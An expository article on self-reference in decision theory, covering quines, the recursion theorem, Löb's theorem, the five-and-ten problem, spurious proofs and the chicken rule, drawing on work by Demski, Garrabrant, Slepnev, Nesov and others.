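# Self-reference in toy decision problems: which forms can be formalised

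## How a program can refer to itself, and what counts as a solution

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among actions when it prefers some results to others. Usually the agent is separate from the problem, with a list of actions and a function that gives the result of each, and it picks the action with the best result. Self-reference arises when the agent is part of the situation it reasons about. A predictor may have read the agent's source code, a copy of the agent may face the same choice, or the agent may know enough about itself to work out what it will do. Logicians, computer scientists and philosophers study such cases through toy problems, usually with two actions and payoffs that everyone knows, so that any difficulty must come from the self-reference rather than ignorance about the world.

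*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares a person playing a video game with a robot that lives inside its environment. The player can treat the game as a function from button presses to pictures. The robot has no such function, because its own choice is a fact about the environment it is part of. The standard arithmetic can also fail. To evaluate an action, an agent commonly computes the probability of each result given that action, which means dividing by the probability of the action. If the agent knows that it will not take the action, that probability is zero and the calculation gives 0/0, which is undefined.

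In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) ask which actions a deterministic procedure "could have taken", given that it will take exactly one in a deterministic environment. An answer needs counterfactuals, which are statements of what would happen if the agent took an action, including one it will not take. They held that no satisfactory theory of counterfactuals existed.

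### An agent program inside a world program

*What a reduction of “could” could look like* (Slepnev, 2010) restates the question in terms of two computer programs. The agent program A() takes no input and returns a number that stands for an action. The world program U() calls A() and returns the resulting payoff. Both programs are deterministic, and A() has access to the source code of both. The task is to write A() so that U() returns as much as possible, for many world programs that the programmer has not seen.

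In Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle, an agent can take only a closed box (action 1) or take both the closed box and an open one (action 2). The open box holds 1,000 dollars. The closed box holds a million dollars if a predictor foresaw action 1, and nothing if the predictor foresaw action 2.

```
def U():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if A() == 2 else 1000000
    return box2 + (box1 if A() == 2 else 0)
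```

The first call to A() represents the predictor and the second represents the choice. We can tell from this text, without looking at the code of A(), that if A() = 1 then U() = 1,000,000, and if A() = 2 then U() = 1,000.

Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, warns against treating A() as an input to U() that one could set to 1 or 2, because U() has no inputs. Pasting the code of A() into U() gives a constant program, whose output follows from its text alone. In Nesov's version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor runs A2(), a program with different code that always returns the same number as A(). An agent that looks for its own name in U() finds only the call to A(), so it overlooks its influence on the prediction, holds the prediction fixed, and concludes that taking both boxes is worth 1,000 dollars more. The agent therefore has to work out by reasoning how U() depends on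 A(), and a problem statement that specifies this dependence in advance may specify the wrong one.

How can an agent influence a program whose output already follows from its text? Nesov replies that the agent usually cannot deduce that output beforehand, and that it makes statements about its own action true or false by deciding. Formal logic complicates this, because an "if ... then" statement counts as true whenever its first half is false. Suppose A() returns 1. Then "if A() = 2 then U() = 1,000" is true, and so is "if A() = 2 then U() = 0", along with every other statement that begins the same way. An agent therefore cannot identify the sensible counterfactual by truth alone, and much of the work on these problems concerns what an agent can *prove*.

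### How a program gets hold of its own text

Slepnev's setting takes for granted that A() can read its own source code. If it has to carry that code inside itself, this looks impossible at first, since a program that stores its own text must also store the text of the part that does the storing, and so on without end. The way out is to store a template with a gap in it and then fill the gap with the template. In Python:

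```
t = 't = %r\nme = t %% t\nprint(len(me))'
me = t % t
print(len(me))
```

The first line stores the template, in which `%r` marks the gap (`\n` is a line break and `%%` an ordinary percent sign). The second line puts a quoted copy of the template into the gap. The result is, character for character, the text of the whole three-line program, and the last line can do anything with it. Here it prints the length, which is 67. If the last line and its copy in the template were `print(me)` instead, the program would be a quine, a program that outputs its own source.

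Nothing depends on Python. Stephen Kleene proved the general result, the recursion theorem, in 1938, and *A Programming Language Oriented Approach to Computability* (2014) has the version that matters most here: every procedure might as well use its own source code. More exactly, for any program R that takes two inputs there is a program e such that, for every input y, running e on y gives the same result as running R on the pair (text of e, y). The proof is the template trick again:

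1. For any program text x, let s(x) be the text of a program that takes an input y and runs x on the pair (x, y). Writing down s(x), given x, is a mechanical job.
2. Let q be the program that takes a pair (x, y) and computes R(s(x), y).
3. Let e be s(q). On input y, e runs q on (q, y), which computes R(s(q), y), and that is R(e, y).

*A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013) gives a small application, a program that prints 1 if its input is its own text and 0 otherwise. This is the program that results when R compares its two inputs. The same method can also give two programs access to each other's text, and Demski and Garrabrant use it to let A() and U() refer to each other.

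The recursion theorem guarantees a program for every self-referential specification, but it doesn't guarantee that the program ever returns anything. This is easier to see in a second form of the theorem, which *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) restates. For every computable way f of rewriting program texts, some program e behaves exactly as its rewritten version f(e) does. Such an e is a fixed point of f. Suppose f turns any program into "run that program and add one to its output". No number equals itself plus one, but f still has a fixed point, a program that starts itself and waits forever for a result to add one to. Neither e nor f(e) ever returns anything, so they behave alike.

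### How a sentence can speak of its own provability

We can learn a program's output by running the program or by proving a theorem about it, and a proof can settle the output in cases where direct simulation would be circular. The usual system for such proofs is Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers. Norrish's *Gödel II* builds PA by adding induction to Robinson arithmetic, a short list of axioms for zero, successor, addition and multiplication. Under induction, for each formula P, if P holds of 0, and P(m) implies P(m + 1) for every m, then P holds of every number. This gives PA infinitely many axioms, but a program can still check whether a given formula is one of them, and therefore whether a given text is a valid proof.

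Formulas, proofs and programs are all texts, and texts can be coded as numbers, as files are on a computer. PA is a theory about numbers, but this coding lets it express sentences about programs and about its own proofs. Oberhoff (2024), in *What If Turing Had Preceded Gödel?*, argues that the famous theorems in this area concern computation first and arithmetic only second, since they rely on PA's ability to represent every computable function. In particular, whenever a program halts with some output, PA proves that it does, by a proof that follows the computation step by step.

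Levine (2026) stresses in *Math for AI Safety* that two similar notations must be kept apart. "PA ⊢ φ" is a statement from outside PA that PA has a proof of φ. "□φ" is a sentence of arithmetic within PA, meaning that some number codes a proof of φ. Because □φ is a sentence within PA, PA can use it as a premise and may or may not prove it.

The diagonal lemma does for sentences what the recursion theorem does for programs. Take any formula ψ(x) that expresses a property of the number x. The lemma supplies a sentence G for which PA proves

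G ↔ ψ(code of G),

so that G holds exactly if its own code has the property ψ. For the construction, let d(n) be the code of the sentence one gets by taking the formula with code n and putting the number n in place of its variable. Let θ(x) be the formula ψ(d(x)), let k be the code of θ, and let G be θ(k). By definition d(k) is then the code of G, so G, which is ψ(d(k)), amounts to ψ(code of G). As with the Python program, G does not contain itself. It contains a recipe that produces its code.

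Kurt Gödel's example uses the property "has no proof", which gives a sentence G with PA ⊢ G ↔ ¬□G. Suppose PA proved G. Then PA would also prove □G, because the proof of G can be checked in PA. But PA would also prove ¬□G, which follows from G by the equivalence. This is a contradiction, so if PA is consistent, it does not prove G.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows because PA can carry out that argument itself. If ⊥ stands for a plain falsehood such as 0 = 1, the sentence ¬□⊥ expresses that PA is consistent. PA proves that ¬□⊥ implies ¬□G, and therefore that ¬□⊥ implies G. If PA also proved ¬□⊥, it would prove G, which a consistent PA cannot do. So PA, if consistent, does not prove its own consistency.

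### Löb's theorem

People who use PA trust it. Yudkowsky (2020) observes in *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* that, in our experience, whatever PA proves turns out to be true. We would therefore like PA to prove "if φ has a proof, then φ" for every φ, but Martin Löb showed in 1955 that PA can prove this only when it can already prove φ.

**Löb's theorem.** If PA ⊢ □φ → φ, then PA ⊢ φ.

PA proves "if φ is provable then φ" only when it proves φ anyway. The idea behind the proof is an old trick for proving anything, which the Open Logic Project, a free logic textbook, illustrates with Santa Claus. Let X be the sentence "if X is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose X is true. Then what X expresses holds, and since X is true, Santa Claus exists. This shows that if X is true, then Santa Claus exists, which is X itself. So X is true, and therefore Santa Claus exists.

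PA blocks the trick because it has no formula for "true". It does have one for "provable", and the argument survives the swap except at one point: from "φ is provable" PA cannot in general pass to φ. The hypothesis of Löb's theorem supplies that missing step. The proof needs three facts about □, which hold for all sentences φ and ψ:

- (a) If PA ⊢ φ, then PA ⊢ □φ.
- (b) PA ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
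- (c) PA ⊢ □φ → □□φ.

Fact (a) holds because PA can check any actual proof, (b) because one can join two proofs end to end, and (c) because PA can carry out the argument for (a). Now assume PA ⊢ □φ → φ.

1. By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence χ with PA ⊢ χ ↔ (□χ → φ).
2. From the left-to-right half of step 1, by (a) and (b): PA ⊢ □χ → □(□χ → φ).
3. By (b) again: PA ⊢ □χ → (□□χ → □φ).
4. By (c), PA ⊢ □χ → □□χ, and so PA ⊢ □χ → □φ.
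5. By the assumption: PA ⊢ □χ → φ.
6. This is the right-hand side of step 1, so PA ⊢ χ.
7. By (a): PA ⊢ □χ. With step 5, PA ⊢ φ.

*Löb's Lemma* recommends separating the parts of the argument that use the assumption from those that don't. In the argument as laid out above, only step 5 uses the assumption, and the earlier steps hold for any φ.

Gödel's second theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem in which φ is ⊥, as Levine notes, because □⊥ → ⊥ is another way to write that PA is consistent, so if PA proved it, PA would prove ⊥. Löb's theorem can also be derived from Gödel's, which *A Proof of Löb's Theorem using Computability Theory* describes as more intuitive. Suppose PA ⊢ □φ → φ, and add ¬φ to PA as an axiom. The enlarged system proves ¬□φ, that PA has no proof of φ. This is the same as proving that PA and ¬φ are consistent together, so the enlarged system proves its own consistency.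 Gödel's second theorem also applies to the enlarged system, so that system must be inconsistent. Then ¬φ contradicts PA, and PA proves φ.

In *New report* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Patrick LaVictoire says the theorem is relevant to decisions because it illustrates the basic kind of self-reference that arises when an algorithm considers its own output as part of the universe.

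```
def A():
    for p in all_PA_proofs():        # shortest first
        if proves(p, "A() == 1"):
            return 1
```

The program A searches through every proof in PA for a proof that A() returns 1, and returns 1 if it finds one. It does halt and return 1, though it might seem just as coherent that no proof exists and the search goes on forever. Let φ be the sentence "A() returns 1". PA proves from the code that if φ has a proof, the search will reach one and A will return 1. That is, PA ⊢ □φ → φ, so PA ⊢ φ by Löb's theorem. The search therefore finds a proof of φ, and A returns 1.

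### Predicting oneself and doing the opposite

If `return 1` in that program is changed to `return 2`, the program runs forever, assuming PA is consistent. If PA had a proof of "A() returns 1", the search would find it and the program would return 2. PA could then prove "A() returns 2" by following the computation, which would make PA inconsistent. PA cannot prove that the program runs forever, because that would mean proving that "A() returns 1" has no proof. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so PA would be proving its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

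A more direct version replaces the proof search with a predictor. Let P be any program that takes a program text, always halts, and answers 0 or 1 as its forecast of what that program will return. By the recursion theorem one can write

```
def D():
    return 1 - P(source_of_D)
```

Since P halts, D halts too, returning 0 if P forecasts 1 and 1 if P forecasts 0. P is therefore wrong about D. This holds for any such P, so no program can both halt on every input and correctly forecast every program that returns 0 or 1.

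This rules out only a correct, always-halting predictor that D itself consults. Any other program can run D and report the result, because P halts. If P tries to predict D by simulating it, P runs D, which calls P, which runs D again, and neither ever returns. This is the same fixed point as in the "add one" example, and it is consistent but not very useful. Another way to avoid the contradiction is to let the predictor answer at random.

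Philosophers knew a physical version of the puzzle long before. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, traces it through a 1965 paper by Michael Scriven to an earlier one by Karl Popper. Her version is a box with a red and a green light, which flashes red when someone feeds it the prediction "green", and green when the prediction is "red". Anyone could build such a box in a deterministic world. A predictor who has to reveal the forecast to the box will fail, and Ismael argues that more data and computing power would not help, because any calculation of the light's colour from the data has to pass through the prediction itself. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) brings the puzzle closer to decision theory by making one man, Bob, both the predictor and the box. Bob is very good at forecasting his own behaviour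 and likes to defy every forecast he makes, but he cannot succeed at both.

Ismael also shows that the same kind of loop can be harmless, or can even allow more than one correct answer. A machine asked whether the answer it is about to display is "no" cannot answer correctly. If it displays "no", the correct answer was "yes", and if it displays "yes", the correct answer was "no". Both answers are self-defeating, because giving either one makes it false. If the machine is instead asked whether the answer it is about to display is "yes", both answers are self-fulfilling, because giving either one makes it true, and no knowledge of the world favours one over the other.

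Decisions look more like the second question. *On decision-prediction fixed points* suggests that, for an agent that models itself well enough, predicting an action and deciding on it become the same thing in the limit. If the agent does whatever it predicts it will do, a prediction of any available action would be correct, so the agent can't use accuracy to choose an action. Proof is stricter than prediction. If PA proved both "if A() = 1 is provable, then A() = 1" and the matching sentence for 2, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove that A() returns 1 and that A() returns 2. A consistent PA can therefore prove at most one of the two conditionals, and which one, if either, depends on the details of the agent's code.

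### Four tests

These examples fail, where they fail, in quite different ways. The following tests are this reference's own way of keeping the failures apart.

1. **Does the definition have a solution?** A solution is a fixed point: an assignment of actions, truth values or probabilities that the definition maps to itself. A program that reverses the forecast of a perfect predictor has none, if the forecast must be 0 or 1.
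2. **Is the solution unique?** The question whether the answer will be "yes" has two correct answers. A definition like that does not determine what the agent does until someone adds a rule for choosing.
3. **Can a program compute it?** "Return 1 if φ has a proof in PA, and 2 otherwise" has exactly one correct value for each φ, and no program gives that value for every φ.
4. **Does the agent then take the better action?** From inside, A() may be unable to tell where it ends and U() begins, but an observer can. The discussion below Slepnev's post offers the natural measure: put different agent programs in the place of A() and compare what U() returns.

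The fourth test is separate from the other three. In the five-and-ten problem, which Demski and Garrabrant work through, an agent chooses between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. Its program is well defined and halts, and every theorem it relies on has a valid proof, but the agent still takes the five-dollar bill.

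## Why an agent that searches for proofs about itself can take the smaller prize

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it cares only about how much money it gets. The problem has no predictor, no second player and no hidden information. Demski and Garrabrant write the problem and an agent for it as two programs that have access to each other's text. In slightly adapted form:

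```
def U():
    if A() == 10: return 10
    if A() == 5:  return 5

def A():
    for p in PA_proofs_up_to_some_limit():
        if p proves "(A() == 5 implies U() == x) and
                     (A() == 10 implies U() == y)"
           for some x, y in {0, 5, 10} with x > y:
            return 5
    return 10
```

The agent searches for a proof that taking the five is better than taking the ten. If it finds one, it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten. If the search is long enough, the agent finds such a proof and takes the five, even though the five is not better and we would expect the search to find nothing.

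### The derivation

Let P be the sentence "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0". The first half is plainly true. The second half looks false, since U() returns 10 whenever A() does. But if the agent takes the five, the second half has a false premise and is therefore true. PA can follow this reasoning:

1. PA ⊢ A() = 5 → U() = 5. This follows from the code of U.
2. PA ⊢ A() = 5 → (A() = 10 → U() = 0). A() returns only one number, so if it returns 5, then "A() = 10" is false and implies anything.
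3. Steps 1 and 2 together give PA ⊢ A() = 5 → P.
4. PA ⊢ □P → A() = 5. This follows from the code of A. P has the form the agent looks for, with x = 5 and y = 0, so if P has a proof, the agent will find a reason to return 5.
5. Steps 3 and 4 together give PA ⊢ □P → P.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ P.

So P has a proof, the search succeeds, and the agent takes the five.

*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* points out that the decisive step amounts to "if I can prove I will take $5, then I'll take $5". This is because P and "A() = 5" are equivalent, given the code. Step 3 shows that "A() = 5" implies P. Conversely, suppose P is true. If A() were 10, U() would be 0 according to P and 10 according to the code of U, which is impossible. The program returns either 5 or 10, so A() is 5. The agent is therefore in effect the earlier program that returns 1 if it can prove that it returns 1. The post's example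 is an agent that chooses between coffee, worth 1, and killing itself, worth −100. It kills itself if it can prove that it will, and otherwise drinks the coffee, so by Löb's theorem it kills itself.

Demski and Garrabrant call the proof of P a *spurious proof*. The proof is valid and P is true, but the agent treats "if A() = 10 then U() = 0" as information about what the ten-dollar bill is worth, when the statement is true only because the agent doesn't take that bill. LessWrong's *Spurious Counterfactuals* defines the wider class as low evaluations of an action that an agent can prove only because they are self-fulfilling.

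The agent can also prove the sensible statement, "if A() = 10 then U() = 10". This doesn't conflict with the spurious statement, because together they imply that A() is not 10, which is correct. A longer search doesn't help, since the program acts only on proofs that favour the five. If the search had been too short to find the spurious proof, the agent would have reached the last line of its program and taken the ten.

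### What the argument needs from the search

Step 4 needs care because □P means that P has a proof, however long, but the agent stops searching at a limit, so a proof beyond that limit has no effect on what it does. For the program above, □ therefore has to mean "has a proof within the limit", and the ordinary version of Löb's theorem does not cover that case. Its proof assumes that two proofs can always be joined into a longer one. A program that reads proofs of up to a million characters, say, may accept each of two proofs but reject their combination because it is too long.

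This objection fails because Löb's theorem has a bounded version, so a limit on the search protects the agent only if the limit is small. Critch (2016) proved a version that holds once the limit is large enough, in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) obtains it from a weaker assumption about how long a system's proofs about its own proofs must be. LaVictoire had already answered the general worry in the discussion of his notes, *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research* (2015), where he said that with large enough bounds, the phenomena that rest on Löb's theorem behave as they do in the unbounded case.

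The stopping rule matters more. *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* presents a dilemma about step 4. If the agent stops at the first proof that ranks the two actions, in either order, then the existence of a proof of P doesn't settle what the agent does, because it may find a proof that ten is better first. To derive step 4, PA would have to prove that no such proof comes first, which it can't do in general. If the agent instead searches only for a proof of P, step 4 holds, but the agent is "pretty weird", since its programmer has told it to wait for a proof of one arbitrary sentence and then take the five.

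The program above falls between these cases. It accepts any x greater than y, so it does not single out P, but it never stops early for a proof in favour of ten. No rival proof can therefore end the search before it reaches the proof of P, and step 4 holds. The objection is right that the derivation depends on this asymmetry, so the derivation does not prove that every agent that searches for proofs takes the five.

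The same asymmetry explains why Löb's theorem does not equally show that the agent takes the ten. The commenters Jozdien and Eigil Rischel asked about this in the discussion of *Decision Theory*, a 2018 post by Demski and Garrabrant. Let P′ be "if A() = 10 then U() = 10, and if A() = 5 then U() = 0". The argument would require PA to prove that if P′ has a proof, the agent takes the ten. But while one proof in favour of five is enough for the agent to take the five, it takes the ten only when it finds no such proof. A proof of P′ rules out a proof of P only if PA is consistent, and PA cannot prove its own consistency. Rischel worked this out after a reply from another commenter.

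Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" by building the asymmetry in. They then consider an even-handed agent, which accepts any proof about what the two actions lead to and takes the better action. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the ten, because a very short proof shows that five yields 5 and ten yields 10. This can change if U() is replaced with a program that provably returns the same payoffs but is much harder to analyse. The sensible proof has to work through this code, so it gets longer as the code gets more complicated. A spurious proof can skip most of the code, because it only has to establish that the agent won't take the ten. Once the code is complicated enough, the spurious proof is shorter. Demski adds, in the discussion of the post, that people who build theorem provers think of proofs as fixed objects to be found, and don't usually ask how the order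 of the search might affect which theorems are true. A programmer could easily pick a prover that happens to favour the five.

### A valid proof from a hostile source

The design that started this line of work, Slepnev's agent in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, is more careful than the program above. It first collects every theorem of the form "A() = a implies U() = u" that it can prove within a length limit, then takes the action with the largest u. In the simple five-and-ten problem, it finds "A() = 10 implies U() = 10" and takes the ten.

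Slepnev also explained why false premises wouldn't lead this agent into a contradiction. Suppose it could prove, well within its search limit, that it will not take the five. From that it could prove that taking the five yields a million dollars. It would then take the five, so PA would have proved something false about a computation that PA can check, which can't happen if PA is consistent.

That argument guarantees only the theorem about the action the agent takes, since the agent makes its premise true, and not the theorems about the other actions. Fallenstein (2013), in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, makes the point in its simplest form. If the agent takes the five, then "if A() = 10 then U() = 1" is true, and nothing obvious stops the agent from proving it and using it as a reason to take the five. A commenter on Slepnev's post doubted that his agent would go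 wrong in this way unless the world was so complicated that the proofs became too long. The agent is protected because it sees all the short theorems before it chooses.

Slepnev removed that protection in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), after Nesov and another reader had asked for a formal version of Fallenstein's worry. (UDT is updateless decision theory, which his agents were meant to model.) Here the agent doesn't search at all. Another program, Q(), hands it a proof, and the agent checks it:

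```
def U():
    if A(Q()) == 1: return 5
    return 10

def A(proof):
    for a in actions:
        for u in payoffs:
            if proves(proof, best(a, u)): return a
    ...                  # otherwise decide in some other way
```

Action 1 is worth 5 and any other action is worth 10. The notation best(a, u) means that action a yields u and that no other action yields more. The agent takes a if the proof establishes such a sentence, which seems to be exactly what one would want to know before choosing a. The function Q() lets a proof refer to itself when it makes a statement about what the agent does with it. The proof cannot quote itself in full, because it would have to contain its own text and more. It can instead call itself "the output of Q()", which is the same device of storing a recipe in place of the text.

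Let X be the sentence "if A(Q()) = 1 then U() = 5, and if A(Q()) ≠ 1 then U() ≤ 5". A hostile Q() goes through all proofs until it finds a proof of X, and returns it. If X has a proof, Q() will find it, and A will check it and return 1. U() is then 5, so the first half of X is true, and the second half is true because its premise is false. PA can carry out this reasoning, so PA ⊢ □X → X, and by Löb's theorem X has a proof. Q() finds it, and the agent takes the action worth 5.

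This is stronger evidence than the first program provides, because A treats its actions alike and would accept a proof in favour of action 2 just as readily. All the bias is in Q(), which returns only valid proofs. So an agent that accepts only valid proofs is still vulnerable to whoever chooses which proofs it sees.

Slepnev imagines that U() does a long, pointless computation before it returns 10. The natural proof that action 2 is best becomes longer, while the spurious proof for action 1 stays about the same length because it can ignore that branch. A proof searcher that begins with the actions likely to have short proofs may then supply the spurious one, even if its designer only wanted to save time. If the long computation returns 0 instead of 10, action 1 is the best choice, and the agent may choose correctly because of a spurious proof. We therefore can't always tell from an agent's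 choice whether its reasons were sound. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) adds that it makes no difference whether an adversary supplies the proof or the agent thinks of it unaided, if the agent always obeys a proof about its own action.

An agent that uses probabilities instead of proofs has the same weakness. A comment below Slepnev's 2010 post imagines an agent that relies on a function to assign probabilities to statements. The world pays 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. An "evil" function assigns 99 per cent to "if A() = 1 then U() = 1" and to "if A() = 2 then U() = 5". The agent takes action 2 and gets 5. Both statements are then true, the first because the agent doesn't take action 1. Scoring the function on its confidence in false statements would therefore reveal no fault.

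### Is the problem artificial?

Ian Televan argued in the discussion of *Decision Theory* that nobody should expect the first agent to take the ten, because its code never instructs it to maximise anything. The program outputs 5 if it finds a certain kind of proof, and it finds one. Demski accepted this description of the program but objected that a programmer who hadn't heard of spurious proofs could write such an agent and expect it to do well, and that "something like this was seriously proposed at some point".

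Fallenstein's note gives a better reason to take the design seriously. An agent can avoid the problem by never comparing actions. It might look for a proof that some action yields at least 7 dollars, and then take that action. Taking the action makes the theorem's premise true, so the theorem can't be true vacuously, and only the ten-dollar bill qualifies. But such an agent has to decide in advance what amount it will settle for. Realistic agents usually can't find the best action, let alone prove that it is the best. Fallenstein therefore considers an agent with a fallback action, which it takes unless it can prove within a time limit that some other action is better. This is a sensible way to build a cautious agent, but it requires comparing actions again. With ten as the fallback and five as the alternative, the agent can prove that if it takes the ten, it gets 1. It then takes the five,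 which makes that conditional vacuously true. Demski and Garrabrant's program has the same structure.

The derivation uses "if φ is provable then φ" only for the sentence P. PA can prove that instance from the agent's code, because the program acts on the proofs it finds. In the comments on *Pitfalls with Proofs*, a plain-language retelling, one reader objects that a system that can prove the principle for every φ is inconsistent, as Gödel's second theorem implies. That is correct, but the derivation doesn't need the general principle.

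Another suggestion is that real agents are never certain what they will do, because hardware fails. Demski and Garrabrant reply that an agent that is 95 per cent sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still go through the argument for the case in which it does. Uncertainty can also make a counterfactual well defined without making it reasonable. They describe an agent that almost always takes the left path and believes that only a cosmic ray striking its circuits could send it right. The agent reasons that it would then be insane, which would have many bad consequences, and concludes that going right is a bad idea. If that is why it goes left, something has gone wrong, since the right path may be good.

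The commenter Gurkenglas noted that the case is different for an agent that actually randomises. If it takes the ten with a small probability ε, its expected payoff is 5 + 5ε, whereas P would lead it to expect 5 − 5ε. P's claim about the ten is no longer vacuous, and the proof does not make itself true. Garrabrant answered that this agent is more than just uncertain, because it sometimes takes the ten. Randomising is one of several possible repairs, and it changes the agent's actions as well as its beliefs.

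The most natural objection is that people take the ten without trouble. Konstantin Surkov asked what in human decision-making could be so hard to formalise. Demski answered that someone who knows she will take the ten may also have absurd beliefs about what would happen if she took the five. She might think that she would have to be blind to do it. The belief is harmless because it only makes the five look worse. A formal agent can be in the same position with the bills swapped. It takes the five, knows that it will, and has absurd beliefs about the ten that prevent it from noticing its mistake.

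People probably avoid this by not thinking about themselves in full. Televan observed that he is "selectively blind" to the fact that he would never choose the worse action when he compares two. Another commenter, Davidmanheim, suggested that we plan with a simplified model of ourselves. For example, someone with a report due in the morning might estimate how tired she would be after different amounts of sleep. Demski accepted the description. An agent that ignores its own source code and treats its action as an input from outside has no difficulty with the five-and-ten problem. But someone must draw the line between the agent and its environment, and Nesov's version of Newcomb's problem showed how easy it is to draw it in the wrong place. It is still an open problem which facts about itself an agent should ignore to get good results reliably.

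Demski and Garrabrant study this problem because it exposes a confusion about what the consequences of an action are, in a setting where everything about the world is known and the agent need only pick the larger sum. They do not expect anyone to build future AI systems in formal logic, or expect machines to fail by working out their own actions. Soares and Fallenstein want an exact procedure that takes a description of a problem and identifies the best decision. They grant that no one could run it, but think that writing it down would show that we understood what a good decision is. LaVictoire has the more practical reason that it is easier to prove theorems about deterministic agents in formal systems, and he compares starting with them to looking under the streetlight first.

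A sceptic can accept all this and still think the lesson is narrow. The derivation uses the "if ... then" of logic as a stand-in for "what would happen if", and it fails at step 2, where the two differ. On this view, there was no reason to expect the substitution to work, and an agent with a proper account of counterfactuals would not have the problem. That diagnosis seems right, but it doesn't supply such an account. Conditional probability, the obvious replacement, is undefined here because it requires dividing by zero.

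## Rules that block misleading proofs

A spurious proof depends on a theorem that the agent will not take some action, such as "A() ≠ 10". One remedy is to write the agent so that PA can never prove such a theorem. In 2011, Nesov found a rule that does this, known as the chicken rule or "playing chicken with the universe": "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity." If the agent finds a proof that it will not take an action, it takes that action at once.

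### The chicken rule with an oracle

Slepnev turned the rule into an agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). A halting oracle is an imaginary device that correctly answers whether any given program halts. A search for a proof halts exactly if the proof exists, so the oracle can also tell the agent whether PA proves a given sentence. In outline, the agent is:

```
def A():
    for a in actions:
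        if PA proves "A() != a": return a
    for a in actions:
        find a u for which PA proves "A() == a implies U() == u"
        (if some action has no such u, give up)
    return the action with the highest u
```

Suppose PA proved, for one or more actions, that the agent does not take them. The agent would return the first such action it checked, making the theorem about that action false. So if PA is sound, meaning that it proves only true sentences, it never proves that the agent avoids an action. Slepnev first wrote that such a theorem would make the system inconsistent, but changed this to "unsound" after a reader corrected him. The theorem wouldn't necessarily make PA inconsistent because the agent acts on the oracle's answers. PA can confirm a "yes" by checking the proof, but it can't in general confirm a "no", so it can't always prove what the agent does and derive a contradiction.

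The rule also prevents misleading proofs about payoffs. In Newcomb's problem, PA proves from the text of U() that action 1 yields 1,000,000 and action 2 yields 1,000. Suppose it also proved that action 1 yields 42. The two payoffs for action 1 contradict each other, so PA would prove A() ≠ 1, which we have just ruled out. PA therefore proves exactly one payoff for each action, so the agent compares the right numbers and takes only the closed box. PA can't prove all of this itself, because it can't prove its own consistency.

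The same argument settles the five-and-ten problem. The spurious derivation needed the step "if P has a proof, the agent takes the five", where P was the sentence that five yields 5 and ten yields 0. With the chicken rule, a proof of P gives a proof that the agent doesn't take the ten, which makes the agent take the ten (if it checks that action first). The step therefore fails, and Löb's theorem can't be used to derive P.

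If PA is sound and proves a payoff for every action, Slepnev's agent provably takes the best action, where "best" means best according to PA's theorems about payoffs. The text of U() need not mark where the agent appears, because PA may be able to prove that a rewritten world program is equivalent to the original. The result extends to a prisoner's dilemma in which both players have the same program and payoffs, but not to games between different programs, where PA often proves no payoff for some action. A reader suggested that the agent could count such actions as worth 0. Slepnev agreed that this would run but would not call the resulting agent optimal. *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* identifies another gap. The last line of the program compares payoffs, and even a halting oracle may not be able to compare arbitrary real numbers.

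No one can build a halting oracle, and an agent without one loses much of the guarantee. An agent that searches only for proofs up to some length is an ordinary program that halts, so its computation can be turned into a PA proof of which action it takes, and therefore that it does not take the others. The chicken rule can only ensure that those proofs are longer than the limit. The rule also has to search for longer proofs than the rest of the program does, because proofs of a true payoff and a false payoff for the same action combine into a proof, longer than either, that the agent does not take that action. The sensible proofs must still be short enough to find. Slepnev disliked the limit in his earlier design because it was a "magic constant" that nobody could derive from the world program.

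### Objections to the rule

The rule works by keeping the agent ignorant, and Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, objects that such an agent seems to deliberately sabotage its knowledge of itself. He also doubts that the rule is stable, since an agent that could edit its own source code might delete it. He finds no easy way to restate the rule in terms of probabilities. In the obvious version, the agent takes any action that has probability zero, but in one framework for assigning probabilities to logical sentences, this may only raise the action's probability to an infinitesimal, a positive number smaller than every ordinary fraction.

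Yet his main result is that, for a certain class of agents, nothing else works. These agents have an oracle, and for each action they check a list of possible payoffs in order and keep the first one that PA proves. The payoff depends only on the action, and PA can prove the true payoff of each action. If an agent keeps a false payoff for some action, PA must have proved that the agent doesn't take that action. PA then proves every payoff for it, so the agent keeps the first one on the list. The agent's behaviour therefore depends only on the true payoffs and the first entry on each list.

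In the five-and-ten problem, suppose the list for the five begins with 5 and the list for the ten begins with 0. If PA proves that the agent doesn't take the ten, the agent records 0 for the ten and 5 for the five, and so doesn't take the ten. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore does prove that the agent doesn't take the ten, and the agent takes the five. Suppose instead that each list begins with a payoff higher than any the world can give. PA could prove such a payoff only for an action that the agent avoids, but the agent would then take an action of that kind, so PA can't prove such a payoff for any action. This amounts to the chicken rule. Benson-Tilsen proves that a designer who knows only the possible actions and payoffs can guarantee the best choice only by starting each list with such an unattainable payoff or with the highest possible payoff, if there is one. The theorem covers only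 agents that search in this way, and he describes it as "some small evidence" that crippled self-knowledge may be unavoidable for an agent that sees every consequence of its beliefs.

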